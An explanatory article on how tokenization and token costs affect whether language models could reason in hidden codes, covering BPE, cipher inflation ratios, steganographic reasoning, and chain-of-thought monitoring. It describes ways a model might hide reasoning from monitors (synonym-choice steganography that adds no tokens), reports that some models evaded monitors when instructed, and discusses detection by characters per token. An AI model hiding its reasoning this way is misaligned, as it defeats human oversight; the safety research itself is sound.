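# How tokenizers and token costs shape the hidden encodings a language model can learn

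## Tokens, token costs and hidden encodings

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each token the model writes takes a round of computation. Much AI safety work relies on reading what a model writes while it works through a problem, but in principle a model could write that working in a private code. Words spelled backwards break into many more tokens than plain English, while other codes, such as choosing between "big" and "large" as an agreed signal, add no tokens. So it isn't obvious whether the demands of using a code keep models writing plainly, and the answer depends on what those demands are.

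### Cutting text into tokens

A fixed program called the tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number before the model processes it, so the model never handles letters. Developers usually build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. BPE starts with single characters, counts all pairs of adjacent pieces in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats. It ignores pairs that cross a word boundary.

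In a toy example, the practice text has nine words: "the" five times, and "thing", "king", "sing" and "in" once each. These counts lead to four merges, and the table shows what each does to the phrase "the thing".

| Merge | Count of the pair | "the thing" after the merge | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | t · h · e · space · t · h · i · n · g | 9 |
| t + h | 6 | th · e · space · th · i · n · g | 7 |
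| th + e | 5 | the · space · th · i · n · g | 6 |
| i + n | 4 | the · space · th · in · g | 5 |
| in + g | 3 | the · space · th · ing | 4 |

The vocabulary (the full list of tokens) now has thirteen entries: the eight letters of the practice text, the space and the four merged pieces. Real vocabularies are much bigger. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) gives 151,669 entries for the Qwen family of open models.

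Common strings get their own tokens, while rare strings stay split into fragments. The toy tokenizer encodes "the" as one token but "hte" as three, because it has no merge for any part of "hte". A shorter string can also take more tokens. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong about odd-looking model reasoning, gives an example from DeepSeek V3.2. The model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens where "Dog" takes one. A longer passage in the same shorthand took 92 tokens, but 89 when the post's author wrote the words out in full.

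### Probabilities, forward passes and bits

To write, a model takes in all the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each written token therefore requires one run of the model, called a forward pass. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 10,046 tokens per problem for the open model QwQ-32B across five mathematics benchmarks, or about 10,000 forward passes per problem.

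The same probabilities determine how much information a token carries. A token to which the model assigns probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely tokens carry more. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit, one with probability 1/8 carries three, and one with probability 0.99 carries about 0.014. The word "time" carries almost no information after "once upon a" because it is so predictable.

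Entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability: H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is highest when every token is equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 100,000 gives log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* calculates this figure to show how little information a single token can carry. Actual text has far lower entropy. Zhao and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's reasoning averaged 1.27 bits per token outside stock phrases, and that the figure fell by 79% inside the longest stock phrases, after the opening word.

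### Why models write their reasoning down

A forward pass contains a fixed number of sequential steps. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer works on the output of the one below, and the pass ends at the top layer. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts 470 sequential operations for one large open model, Qwen3-235B, with five in each of its 94 layers. To solve a problem that needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens, which later passes take as input.

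A model's written working is called its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the scratchpad a person uses for a hard sum. Some of it may be decoration, but reasoning is "load-bearing" when the model needs those tokens to reach its answer.

Since the scratchpad is in English, a monitor (a person or another program) can read it for signs of bad intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in such oversight alongside other methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

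Two training methods affect whether it stays readable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect worked examples and train the model to imitate them by making each next token in the examples more probable.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models typically reward the final answer, so the reward doesn't constrain the wording of the chain of thought. The chain of thought is in English largely because the model first trained on human text. Developers also tend to penalize KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values before reinforcement learning.

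### Three behaviours that sound alike

Suppose a lamp starts switched off, and each instruction in a list either flips the switch or leaves it alone. The task is to say whether the lamp ends up on. This example illustrates three definitions, which follow *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026).

**Encoded reasoning** is step-by-step reasoning in a form that readers can see is odd but cannot follow. For example, a model can track an on/off state by writing "plum, plum, fig, plum", where one fruit means on, the other means off, and each word gives the state after one instruction.

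**Steganographic messaging** hides a given piece of information inside innocent-looking text. Here the prompt already states that the lamp is on, so the model doesn't need the text to work out the answer. It writes a paragraph about gardening that uses "large" rather than "big", and anyone who knows the convention can tell that the lamp is on.

In **steganographic reasoning**, the model carries out the computation in steps hidden inside innocent-looking text. Now the model has only the instructions. It writes gardening advice, and each choice between "big" and "large" records the lamp's state after one more instruction. The model has to look back at the last choice to make the next one, so the advice also serves as a scratchpad.

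The distinction between steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning matters for a safety argument that developers would like to be able to make. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sets out the argument, in which developers show that the model cannot do some dangerous thing without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning if it appeared there. Unreadable text doesn't defeat this argument, because a monitor can treat it as an alarm. Messaging is a real worry when several models might collude, but the model must already have the answer it is passing on. Steganographic reasoning does defeat the argument, because the model carries out the dangerous reasoning in text that looks harmless to the monitor.

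Evidence of one behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of another. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn encoded reasoning and messaging far more readily than steganographic reasoning. Current systems show this split too. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in the model's chain of thought, even though Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors when testers instructed them to.

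Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between a model passing information to another model and passing it to its own later reasoning. But they call their result steganographic, while Schulz and colleagues class it as encoded reasoning because the model made no attempt to look innocuous. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on LessWrong, uses "encoded reasoning" as an umbrella term that includes steganography.

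### What a code costs

"Cheap" can mean at least four things here, and a code can be cheap in one way and ruinous in another.

The most visible overhead of an encoding is extra tokens. The inflation ratio is the number of tokens in the encoded text divided by the number in the plain text. It is 3 for writing "the" as "hte" and about 1 for choosing between "big" and "large". A ratio of 2 would raise QwQ-32B's forward passes per problem from roughly ten thousand to twenty thousand. A ratio of 1 can understate the overhead. Suppose a paragraph about gardening hides the word "lamp". Hiding it adds no tokens if the model was going to write about gardening anyway. But if the paragraph exists only to carry the word, all of its tokens are overhead, and plain working might have needed a dozen.

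A model also needs training before it uses the code reliably. This training happens once, whether developers do it deliberately or it happens by accident, whereas the model has to generate the extra tokens in every answer.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces occasionally, so a model may never discover a code that it is able to learn. Suppose a code earns a reward only when twenty two-way choices in a row are all correct. A model choosing at random would succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and until it does there is nothing to reinforce. Partial rewards or a hint in the prompt shorten the search. Supervised fine-tuning removes it, since the examples already contain the code. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore good evidence of what a model can learn, but poor evidence of what it would discover without examples.

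Finally, a hidden encoding requires more computation per step. The pass that writes "large" has to recover the lamp's previous state, apply the next instruction and continue a coherent sentence about compost, all within the same few hundred sequential operations. If the model instead writes plainly that the lamp is on, the pass only has to handle the lamp. A code can therefore use the same number of tokens as plain text and still fail because it requires too much computation in a single pass.

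Capacity is the maximum number of hidden bits a text can carry, usually given per token. One free choice between two equally likely synonyms carries one bit. If the text must keep the model's ordinary probabilities, so that no statistical test could tell it from normal output, the hidden bits per token cannot exceed the entropy. At 1.27 bits per token, a hundred tokens can hide at most 127 bits, or just under sixteen characters at eight bits each. The lamp needs only one bit per instruction, so it fits easily. A detailed plan needs a longer cover text, so low capacity means using more tokens.

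### The restraint claim

The claim to test, called the restraint claim here, is that these costs make a model less likely to hide its reasoning even if nobody forbids it.

Several writers have argued that efficiency favors reasoning in human language over a hidden encoding. Schulz notes that models must produce comprehensible final answers to earn reward, so they cannot abandon human language, and maintaining a second encoding would be inefficient. A commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that as long as strange reasoning is less efficient than English, both company economics and well-designed reinforcement learning should discourage it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that nearly all the available data spells out its reasoning in natural language, so retraining a model to think in another medium might cost more than it saves.

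When the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought that is twice as long scores no worse, so long as it fits within the length limit. The developer pays for the extra tokens, but this cost doesn't affect the reward unless the developer adds a length penalty, a term that makes longer outputs score lower. Schulz worries that such a penalty could push models toward compressed language that people cannot read. He also worries that the KL penalty, which discourages visible departures from ordinary prose, might therefore favour codes hidden within such prose.

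A model's wording may also drift without any benefit. Other commenters under the same post point to OpenAI's older reasoning model o3, which wrote strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy". Nobody in the thread argues convincingly that this saved tokens. If drift can happen without a benefit, showing that codes are inefficient doesn't rule out drift.

The claim would gain support if codes that hide reasoning used more tokens or lost more accuracy than plain text on the same task, or if models free to word their reasoning as they like kept it readable under reinforcement learning. The best support would be a model that has learned a code and drops it as the penalty per token rises. The most damaging finding would be a code with an inflation ratio near 1 that carries reasoning the model needs to reach its answer, especially if the model learned it through reinforcement learning on the final-answer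 reward alone. Length penalties that made reasoning both shorter and less readable would also count against the claim.

Nobody has caught a production model reasoning steganographically, but this supports the argument about token costs less than it seems to. Schulz and colleagues list three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide anything in their chain of thought, models have too little control over what they write there, or the skill is hard to learn. Only the third has much to do with token costs. Readable reasoning is also ambiguous evidence, because developers may have trained for readability directly, as one commenter suspects Anthropic did.

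The claim also covers only reasoning that has to pass through text, and models seem to need text for less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better text prediction and some changes of architecture improve reasoning with no written chain of thought. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that a model that loops through its layers, or feeds its internal state back to itself instead of a token, can do much more sequential work between one readable word and the next. Redwood Research thinks a change of this kind may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, though it calls the cause unclear. On December 2, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to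 monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-deployment tests. If a model can skip the written steps, the number of tokens needed to encode them gives it no reason to write its reasoning in readable text.

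## Why letter ciphers need more tokens

BPE picks its merges once, from the practice text, and then applies them in the same order to every text. A merge can apply only where its two pieces are adjacent. Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns "the thing" into "gur guvat", which contains neither "th" nor "in", so none of the toy tokenizer's four merges applies. The ciphered phrase therefore takes nine tokens, one for each of its eight letters and one for the space, while the plain phrase takes four. The practice text lacked the letters u, r, v and a, so this count assumes the tokenizer starts with the whole alphabet, much as real tokenizers start with all 256 possible bytes.

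That gives an inflation ratio of 9/4, or 2.25. The ratio also splits into two parts:

R = N(coded) / N(plain) = [C(coded) / C(plain)] × [k(plain) / k(coded)]

Here N is the number of tokens, C is the number of characters, and k is the average number of characters per token. The fraction with C is how much longer the code makes the text in characters, and the fraction with k is how much more finely the tokenizer splits it. Rot13 doesn't change the number of characters, so its whole ratio comes from finer splitting.

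Rot13 takes extra tokens because it doesn't match the text the tokenizer was trained on. If the toy tokenizer had been trained on rot13 text, it would have learned "gu", "gur", "va" and "vat", and "gur guvat" would take four tokens. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues similarly that a BPE tokenizer trained on backwards text would learn a near mirror image of the normal vocabulary. A model can't retrain its tokenizer to fit a code it has started using.

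### Counts on real tokenizers

Real vocabularies contain so many short fragments that ciphered text rarely splits entirely into single letters. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech through GPT-4o's tokenizer. The plain passage took 128 tokens. After a Caesar cipher shifted each letter three places, it took 294, or 2.30 times as many. The average token shrank from 4.8 characters to 2.1. It stayed above one because the ciphered passage still contains letter pairs that happen to be common in English, other languages or computer code. This is a single passage with a single shift, and another shift would produce a different set of common letter pairs.

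Changes much smaller than a cipher also split words into more tokens. In the examples of *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token, but "develoment" is three and "develpoment" is four. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) replaced randomly chosen letters in an essay. The number of characters per token fell exponentially, so the first few replacements lowered it the most. Strings with no pattern also need more tokens. In *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on malicious software, "Hello World" takes two tokens and the shorter "_0x50e6" takes six.

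Zychlinski and Kainan wanted a filter for coded prompts that takes little compute, so they encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, a single cut-off of 2.92 characters per token distinguished plain prompts from coded ones with more than 99% accuracy for each encoding. The best cut-offs for Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 were between 2.69 and 2.81. This makes it harder for a model to use a letter cipher unnoticed, because a monitor can detect the cipher by counting characters and tokens, without reading the text.

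The cut-off also gives a rough floor for the ratio. If a text averages 4.8 characters per token in plain English, like the King passage, and its reversed version averages less than 2.92, the ratio is above 1.6. Base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 printable characters, turns every three bytes into four characters, as BlazingCDN's *What Is Base64 Encoding?* explains. This makes the text a third longer before tokenization, which raises the floor to 2.1. Binary uses eight digits and a space for each character, so its floor is about 14. The tokenizer in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives each digit its own token, so one letter in binary takes eight tokens and the ratio passes 30.

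Text written as letters separated by spaces takes an estimated four times as many tokens as ordinary English. BPE doesn't merge across spaces, but real tokenizers usually store a letter together with the space before it, so each letter takes about one token. An ordinary English token covers nearly four letters, not counting spaces.

The table sets these beside two translations that Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured on the same tokenizer.

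| Code | Inflation ratio on GPT-4o's tokenizer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between synonyms | about 1 | Estimate |
| Swapping common words for other common words | about 1 | Estimate |
| Translation into French | 1.36 | Count |
| Reversed text | above 1.6 | Floor from the cut-off |
| Base64 | above 2.1 | Floor from the cut-off |
| Moving each letter three places | 2.30 | Count |
| Translation into Khmer | 3.24 | Count |
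| Letters separated by spaces | about 4 | Estimate |
| Binary digits | above 14 | Floor from the cut-off |

### Why word-level codes stay near 1

Suppose a code writes "in" for "the" and "king" for "thing". The toy tokenizer cuts "in king" into four tokens (in · space · k · ing), the same number as for "the thing". The code replaces frequent strings with other frequent strings, and the tokenizer has merges for both. Real tokenizers have merges for many more words. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) tested 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles and found that between 61% and 73% of English words were single tokens.

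*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on a code of this type. The researchers used a fixed codebook to replace numerals and task words in worked solutions with other words, leaving the logic unchanged, and then fine-tuned the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 of the rewritten solutions.

The words in the codebook determine how close such a code stays to 1. Roberts and colleagues found that on the 2025 Claude and Gemini tokenizers, the 5,000 most frequent English words averaged fewer than 1.33 tokens each, while words drawn at random from a large dictionary averaged between 2.2 and 2.9. A codebook full of obscure words could therefore use as many tokens as a letter cipher, and one that replaces a word with a phrase could use more. Synonym choice avoids the problem, because the model would have written "big" or "large" anyway.

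### The ceiling

A byte-based tokenizer starts with one token per byte, and each merge can only lower the count, so a text never takes more tokens than it has bytes. Ordinary English characters take one byte each, and Chiu's 24 tokenizers averaged between 4.3 and 5.2 characters per token on English. If a cipher keeps the text the same length and uses only one-byte characters, its ratio can't exceed that range. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb of four bytes per token, which would put the limit at 4. For the King passage the limit is about 4.8, and the Caesar cipher's ratio is less than half that. The toy example has nine characters and nine tokens, so it is already at its limit.

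The maximum number of tokens rises if the code makes the text longer, as binary does, or uses characters that take several bytes. Chiu notes that a Japanese character takes three bytes and becomes three tokens when the vocabulary has no entry for it.

The ceiling also depends on how many tokens the plain text takes. Anthropic's newer tokenizers split ordinary English into more tokens than their rivals do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before (quoted in Willison, 2026). The tokenizer of the fifth Claude generation needed 84,000 tokens for Serval's English corpus, while the others needed 52,000 to 54,000. A ceiling of 4.8 on GPT-4o's tokenizer would be roughly 3 on this one, because the plain text takes more tokens and the ciphered text takes no fewer.

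A larger vocabulary can widen the gap in token counts between English and other text. In an experiment in *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), growing the vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 entries cut token counts more for English than for Southeast Asian languages, and the gap between them widened by 36%. The ratio of a cipher's tokens to plain English tokens can therefore rise without the cipher text getting longer.

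### Human languages as a natural experiment

Translation keeps a text's content but changes nearly all of its strings, so it shows what happens when a model writes in something other than the text its tokenizer fits best. Serval compared the token counts of 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations on seven tokenizers in use in 2026. The ratio of a translation's token count to that of the English is usually called the token premium.

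| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| Claude, fifth generation | 1.45 | 1.15 | – | – |

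Across 124 translations, the median ratio of tokens to the English version was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Chinese takes 5% fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokenizer. The Caesar cipher's ratio of 2.30 is only a little higher than the medians. People use models in languages with ratios near 2 every day, so a ratio of that size doesn't stop a model from writing in a medium when there is a reason to.

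A language's token premium can change a lot from one tokenizer to another. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 tokenizers, the premium for Tamil fell from 9.55 to 2.31, while the premium for Amharic fell only from 9.99 to 6.76. Portuguese had a premium of 1.67 on Pythia, an older open model. On Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, the premium was 0.64, meaning that the Portuguese text needed fewer tokens than the English.

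The tokenizers in these comparisons differ in many ways, so a controlled experiment by Serval is better evidence for the mechanism. Serval trained BPE tokenizers with the same algorithm, amount of text and vocabulary size, and varied only how much of the text was French. The French premium fell from about 1.82 with no French to 1.17 with 25% French.

A language's token premium also depends on factors other than its fit to the tokenizer. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, for 97 languages. Even with equal amounts of data and equal vocabulary sizes, the number of tokens for the same content varied widely across languages. One reason is that languages differ in how often they use spaces, which BPE normally can't merge across. Text length also contributes to a premium.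 The French translations in Serval's corpus had 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and the rest of the French premium comes from splitting the text into shorter tokens. The choice of translation matters a little too. Câmara measured premiums of 1.15 and 1.22 for two Portuguese versions of the Declaration on the same tokenizer. A letter cipher has none of these complications, so its ratio is a cleaner measure of mismatch than any language premium.

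### What a 1,000-token trace costs in cipher

Multiplying by a single ratio is a reasonable way to estimate token counts for longer texts. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that when typing errors were added to test questions, the new token counts were proportional to the old ones. If ciphers behave the same way, a reasoning trace (the chain of thought for one problem) that takes 1,000 tokens in plain English takes about 2,300 under the Caesar cipher. The speed, price and error rate in this table are round numbers chosen for illustration.

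| | Plain English | Caesar cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, and so forward passes | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| Time at 50 tokens per second | 20 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Price at $10 per million tokens | 1 cent | 2.3 cents |
| Whole traces that fit in 200,000 tokens | 200 | 86 |
| Attention comparisons | 500,500 | 2,646,150 |
| Chance of no copying error, at 1 in 10,000 per token | 90% | 79% |

Time and price rise in direct proportion to the ratio, because the model writes one token per pass and companies charge by the token.

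The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, often between 200,000 and 1,000,000 according to *CASHEWS*. A single trace uses little of it, but an agent can use much more if it works over many turns and sends its whole history back to the model each time. Serval simulated an agent that added the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn, under a price list that doubled the rate for prompts over 200,000 tokens. The English version passed that threshold at turn 41. The French version, which used 1.41 times as many tokens, passed it at turn 29. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. A history written entirely in the Caesar cipher would pass the threshold at turn 18.

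Length limits also matter in training. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in rot13. They collected plain responses of up to 1,200 tokens and converted the reasoning to cipher. They found that "tokenization inefficiency" had made the texts longer, so they cut them off at 2,048 tokens. A 1,200-token response would lose its end if the conversion made it more than about 1.7 times as long.

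In attention, a model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so n tokens require n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. This total grows with roughly the square of the length, so a cipher that uses 2.3 times as many tokens needs about 5.3 times as many comparisons. In practice, total computation grows by less than this, because attention is only part of the computation in a pass, as Serval points out, and some models restrict attention to nearby text. A long prompt also makes the increase smaller. With 10,000 tokens of prompt before the trace, the cipher multiplies the trace's comparisons by about 2.4, only slightly more than the ratio of token counts.

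The last row of the table assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both texts, so the chance of making none is 0.9999 raised to the number of tokens. Both assumptions favor the cipher, since a model has seen far less ciphered text than English, though one wrong letter in a ciphered word may do no harm. Longer passages seem to be harder. In *CipherBank* (2025), most models did worse on texts averaging 182 characters than on texts averaging 70, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by less than a point.

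### Where length predicts badly

A text can take many more tokens and still be easy for a model to read. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models plain English with every character as a separate token. This is the finest split possible for English, and it takes about twice as many tokens as the Caesar cipher. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%, though none of them had trained on text split this way. The longer version even helped on some tasks. Llama got better at counting letters, presumably because each letter was now a separate token. However, the models only read text in this form and wrote their answers in ordinary tokens.

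Models may handle unusual tokenization better in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages and found average losses of 16% for Qwen3-8B, 21% for Gemma-3-12B and 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. Losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already split into small pieces. Chiu likewise found that models did better in languages where more words were single tokens, but such languages also tend to have more training data, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. Within English, none of Chiu's tokenizer measures predicted benchmark scores after controlling for model size.

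How surprising the tokens are isn't a reliable guide either. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, the worked solutions to cipher puzzles contained the most surprising tokens of any category, yet accuracy on those puzzles was about 99%. The surprising tokens were mostly the words of the answer.

Short codes are a more serious exception to the link between length and difficulty. Synonym choice adds no tokens in either messaging or reasoning, so token counts can't explain why Schulz and colleagues found reasoning so much harder to train than messaging.

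## How well models read and write ciphers

Whether a model can reason in a code depends on more than the code's length. The model has to write the code correctly and then read back what it wrote. How well it does this depends on how well it has learned which letters its tokens contain, and on how often the code appeared in its training data.

### What a model knows about letters

A token enters the model as an embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. The embedding of "thing" has no separate places for t, h, i, n and g, so the model has to learn spelling from indirect evidence. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, point out that spelling has no explicit tie to meaning, since nothing about a dog requires the letters d, o and g. But spelling can help a model relate words to each other. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary"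 but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so their letters are a useful clue that they are related. Zheng and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why models learn spelling.

Models learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found enough information in the embeddings of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens. It spelled 999 correctly, and its one mistake was "beckend" for "backend".

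A token's embedding holds only part of the model's knowledge of its spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained small classifiers to predict each letter of a token from the internal representations of four open models. The classifiers could identify the first letter from the embedding alone more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but they did steadily worse on later letters. They identified nearly every letter when given the upper layers instead. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose sharply a little under halfway up the network. The models' own spelling accuracy also varied widely. Given three examples, Llama 3 8B correctly spelled 94% of the test tokens from its vocabulary, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, correctly spelled 59%.

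Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, gave 16 open models the same words in two settings, a sentence that merely mentions the word and a question about its letters. In the first setting, about 70% of the letter information their classifiers could find was already in the embedding, and larger models didn't reliably hold more of it. With the question, more letter information appeared in the second half of the network, and this increase was greater in larger models. They leave open what produces it. If the model is working out the letters at that point, then in a letter cipher it uses some of a forward pass's limited sequence of operations to identify letters before it starts shifting them.

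A model that can spell a word may not be able to do anything else with its letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy expected from random answers. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1". *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine advanced models on ten practical tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens, and reported that models still struggle with basic letter tasks.

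### Shifting letters and swapping words

To write "thing" in rot13, a model has to recover the five letters, move each one thirteen places to get "guvat", and find tokens in its vocabulary that spell this string. Those tokens may cover more than one letter each. If they are "gu", "v" and "at", the first forward pass has to shift two letters at once, and each later pass has to work out how much of the word is already written. To use the result, the model then has to reverse these steps.

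A model can use a word-for-word code that writes "king" for "thing" without knowing how either word is spelled, because one familiar token stands for another. But it needs a separate pair for every word in the code. A code for 5,000 words has 5,000 pairs and no rule to generate them, whereas a letter cipher has at most 26 pairs, and rot13 has a one-line rule that generates all of them. A letter cipher is therefore quicker to describe than a word code but takes more work per token.

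### The shifts that GPT-4 knew

Rot13 is one of 25 shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. All 25 require the same skill, but McCoy and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do best on the ones that appeared most often in its training data, regardless of difficulty.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers estimated how common each shift is from C4, a large public collection of web text. They searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" and "the next letter in the alphabet", then read the results and removed false hits, including a gene called ROT2. They counted each document once. These counts cover mentions of a cipher, not text written in it. The researchers also tried searching for ciphered words but found too many accidental matches. For example, "stop" becomes "rsno" under one shift, and RSNO also stands for the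 Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common, with 13 about 60 times as common as 2. McCoy and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary sentences at every shift. The prompts included the shift and one worked example.

| Shift | GPT-4's decoding accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | under 3% |

GPT-3.5 scored 21% at a shift of 13 and zero at every other shift. It's hard to see how a general skill at shifting letters could work for shifts of 1 and 3 but fail for 2. Accuracy doesn't match web frequency perfectly, though, because GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents. Rot13 appears mostly on forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear in texts that explain ciphers.

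GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. It decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it", written with a shift of 2, as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." It also did worse when the right answer was unlikely English. On rot13, its accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for sentences with substituted and scrambled words. Such errors are a problem for a model that writes its reasoning in cipher, because it can misread a step as a sensible sentence that shows no sign of the mistake.

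### Memory, guesswork and arithmetic

The 2023 experiment used short prompts that asked for the answer directly. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, 2024) let models write out the decoding one letter at a time, to separate the effects of memory, answer probability and the number of steps. The answers were all seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens, so that differences in how they split couldn't affect the results. They ranged from common words like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw". GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

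On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. With written steps, its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25. Shifting back 25 places is the same as shifting forward one, so if the model shifts in the shorter direction, a shift of k needs min(k, 26 − k) one-place moves per letter. A small chance of error at each move would produce the observed fall and recovery. A shift of 13 needs the most moves, yet accuracy spiked there. In a regression, the familiarity of the shift, the probability of the answer and the number of moves all had significant effects.

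GPT-4's written steps give a clue to what memory was contributing. This table adds up the study's results for 100 common words.

| | Shift of 4 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Every written letter correct | 26 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 70 |
| Final answer correct despite a wrong letter | 34 | 55 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 made more mistakes in its working but still gave more right answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model could also decode rot13 words directly, without working through the steps, and could use this to correct mistakes in its working. Guessing helped too. A model that has spelled out S, T, A, Z may answer "stay" because "staz" isn't a word. The same habit causes errors when the right answer is nonsense, and accuracy on rot13 fell from 70% for the most common words to 26% for the least likely strings.

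GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the same sums, so the arithmetic wasn't what held it back. Writing out the decoded letters mattered, though. When GPT-4 wrote an asterisk in place of each one, its accuracy dropped to about the level it had with no steps.

### CipherBank and the models since

Both studies told the model which cipher was used, but *CipherBank* made models infer the rule from examples. It applied nine ciphers to 262 short texts, such as invented passport and financial details, to produce 2,358 problems. For each problem, the model saw three pairs of plain and ciphered text and had to decode a new text. An answer counted only if every character was right.

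| Model | Rot13 | Atbash | Reversal | Vigenère | All nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% | 64% | 2% | 45% |
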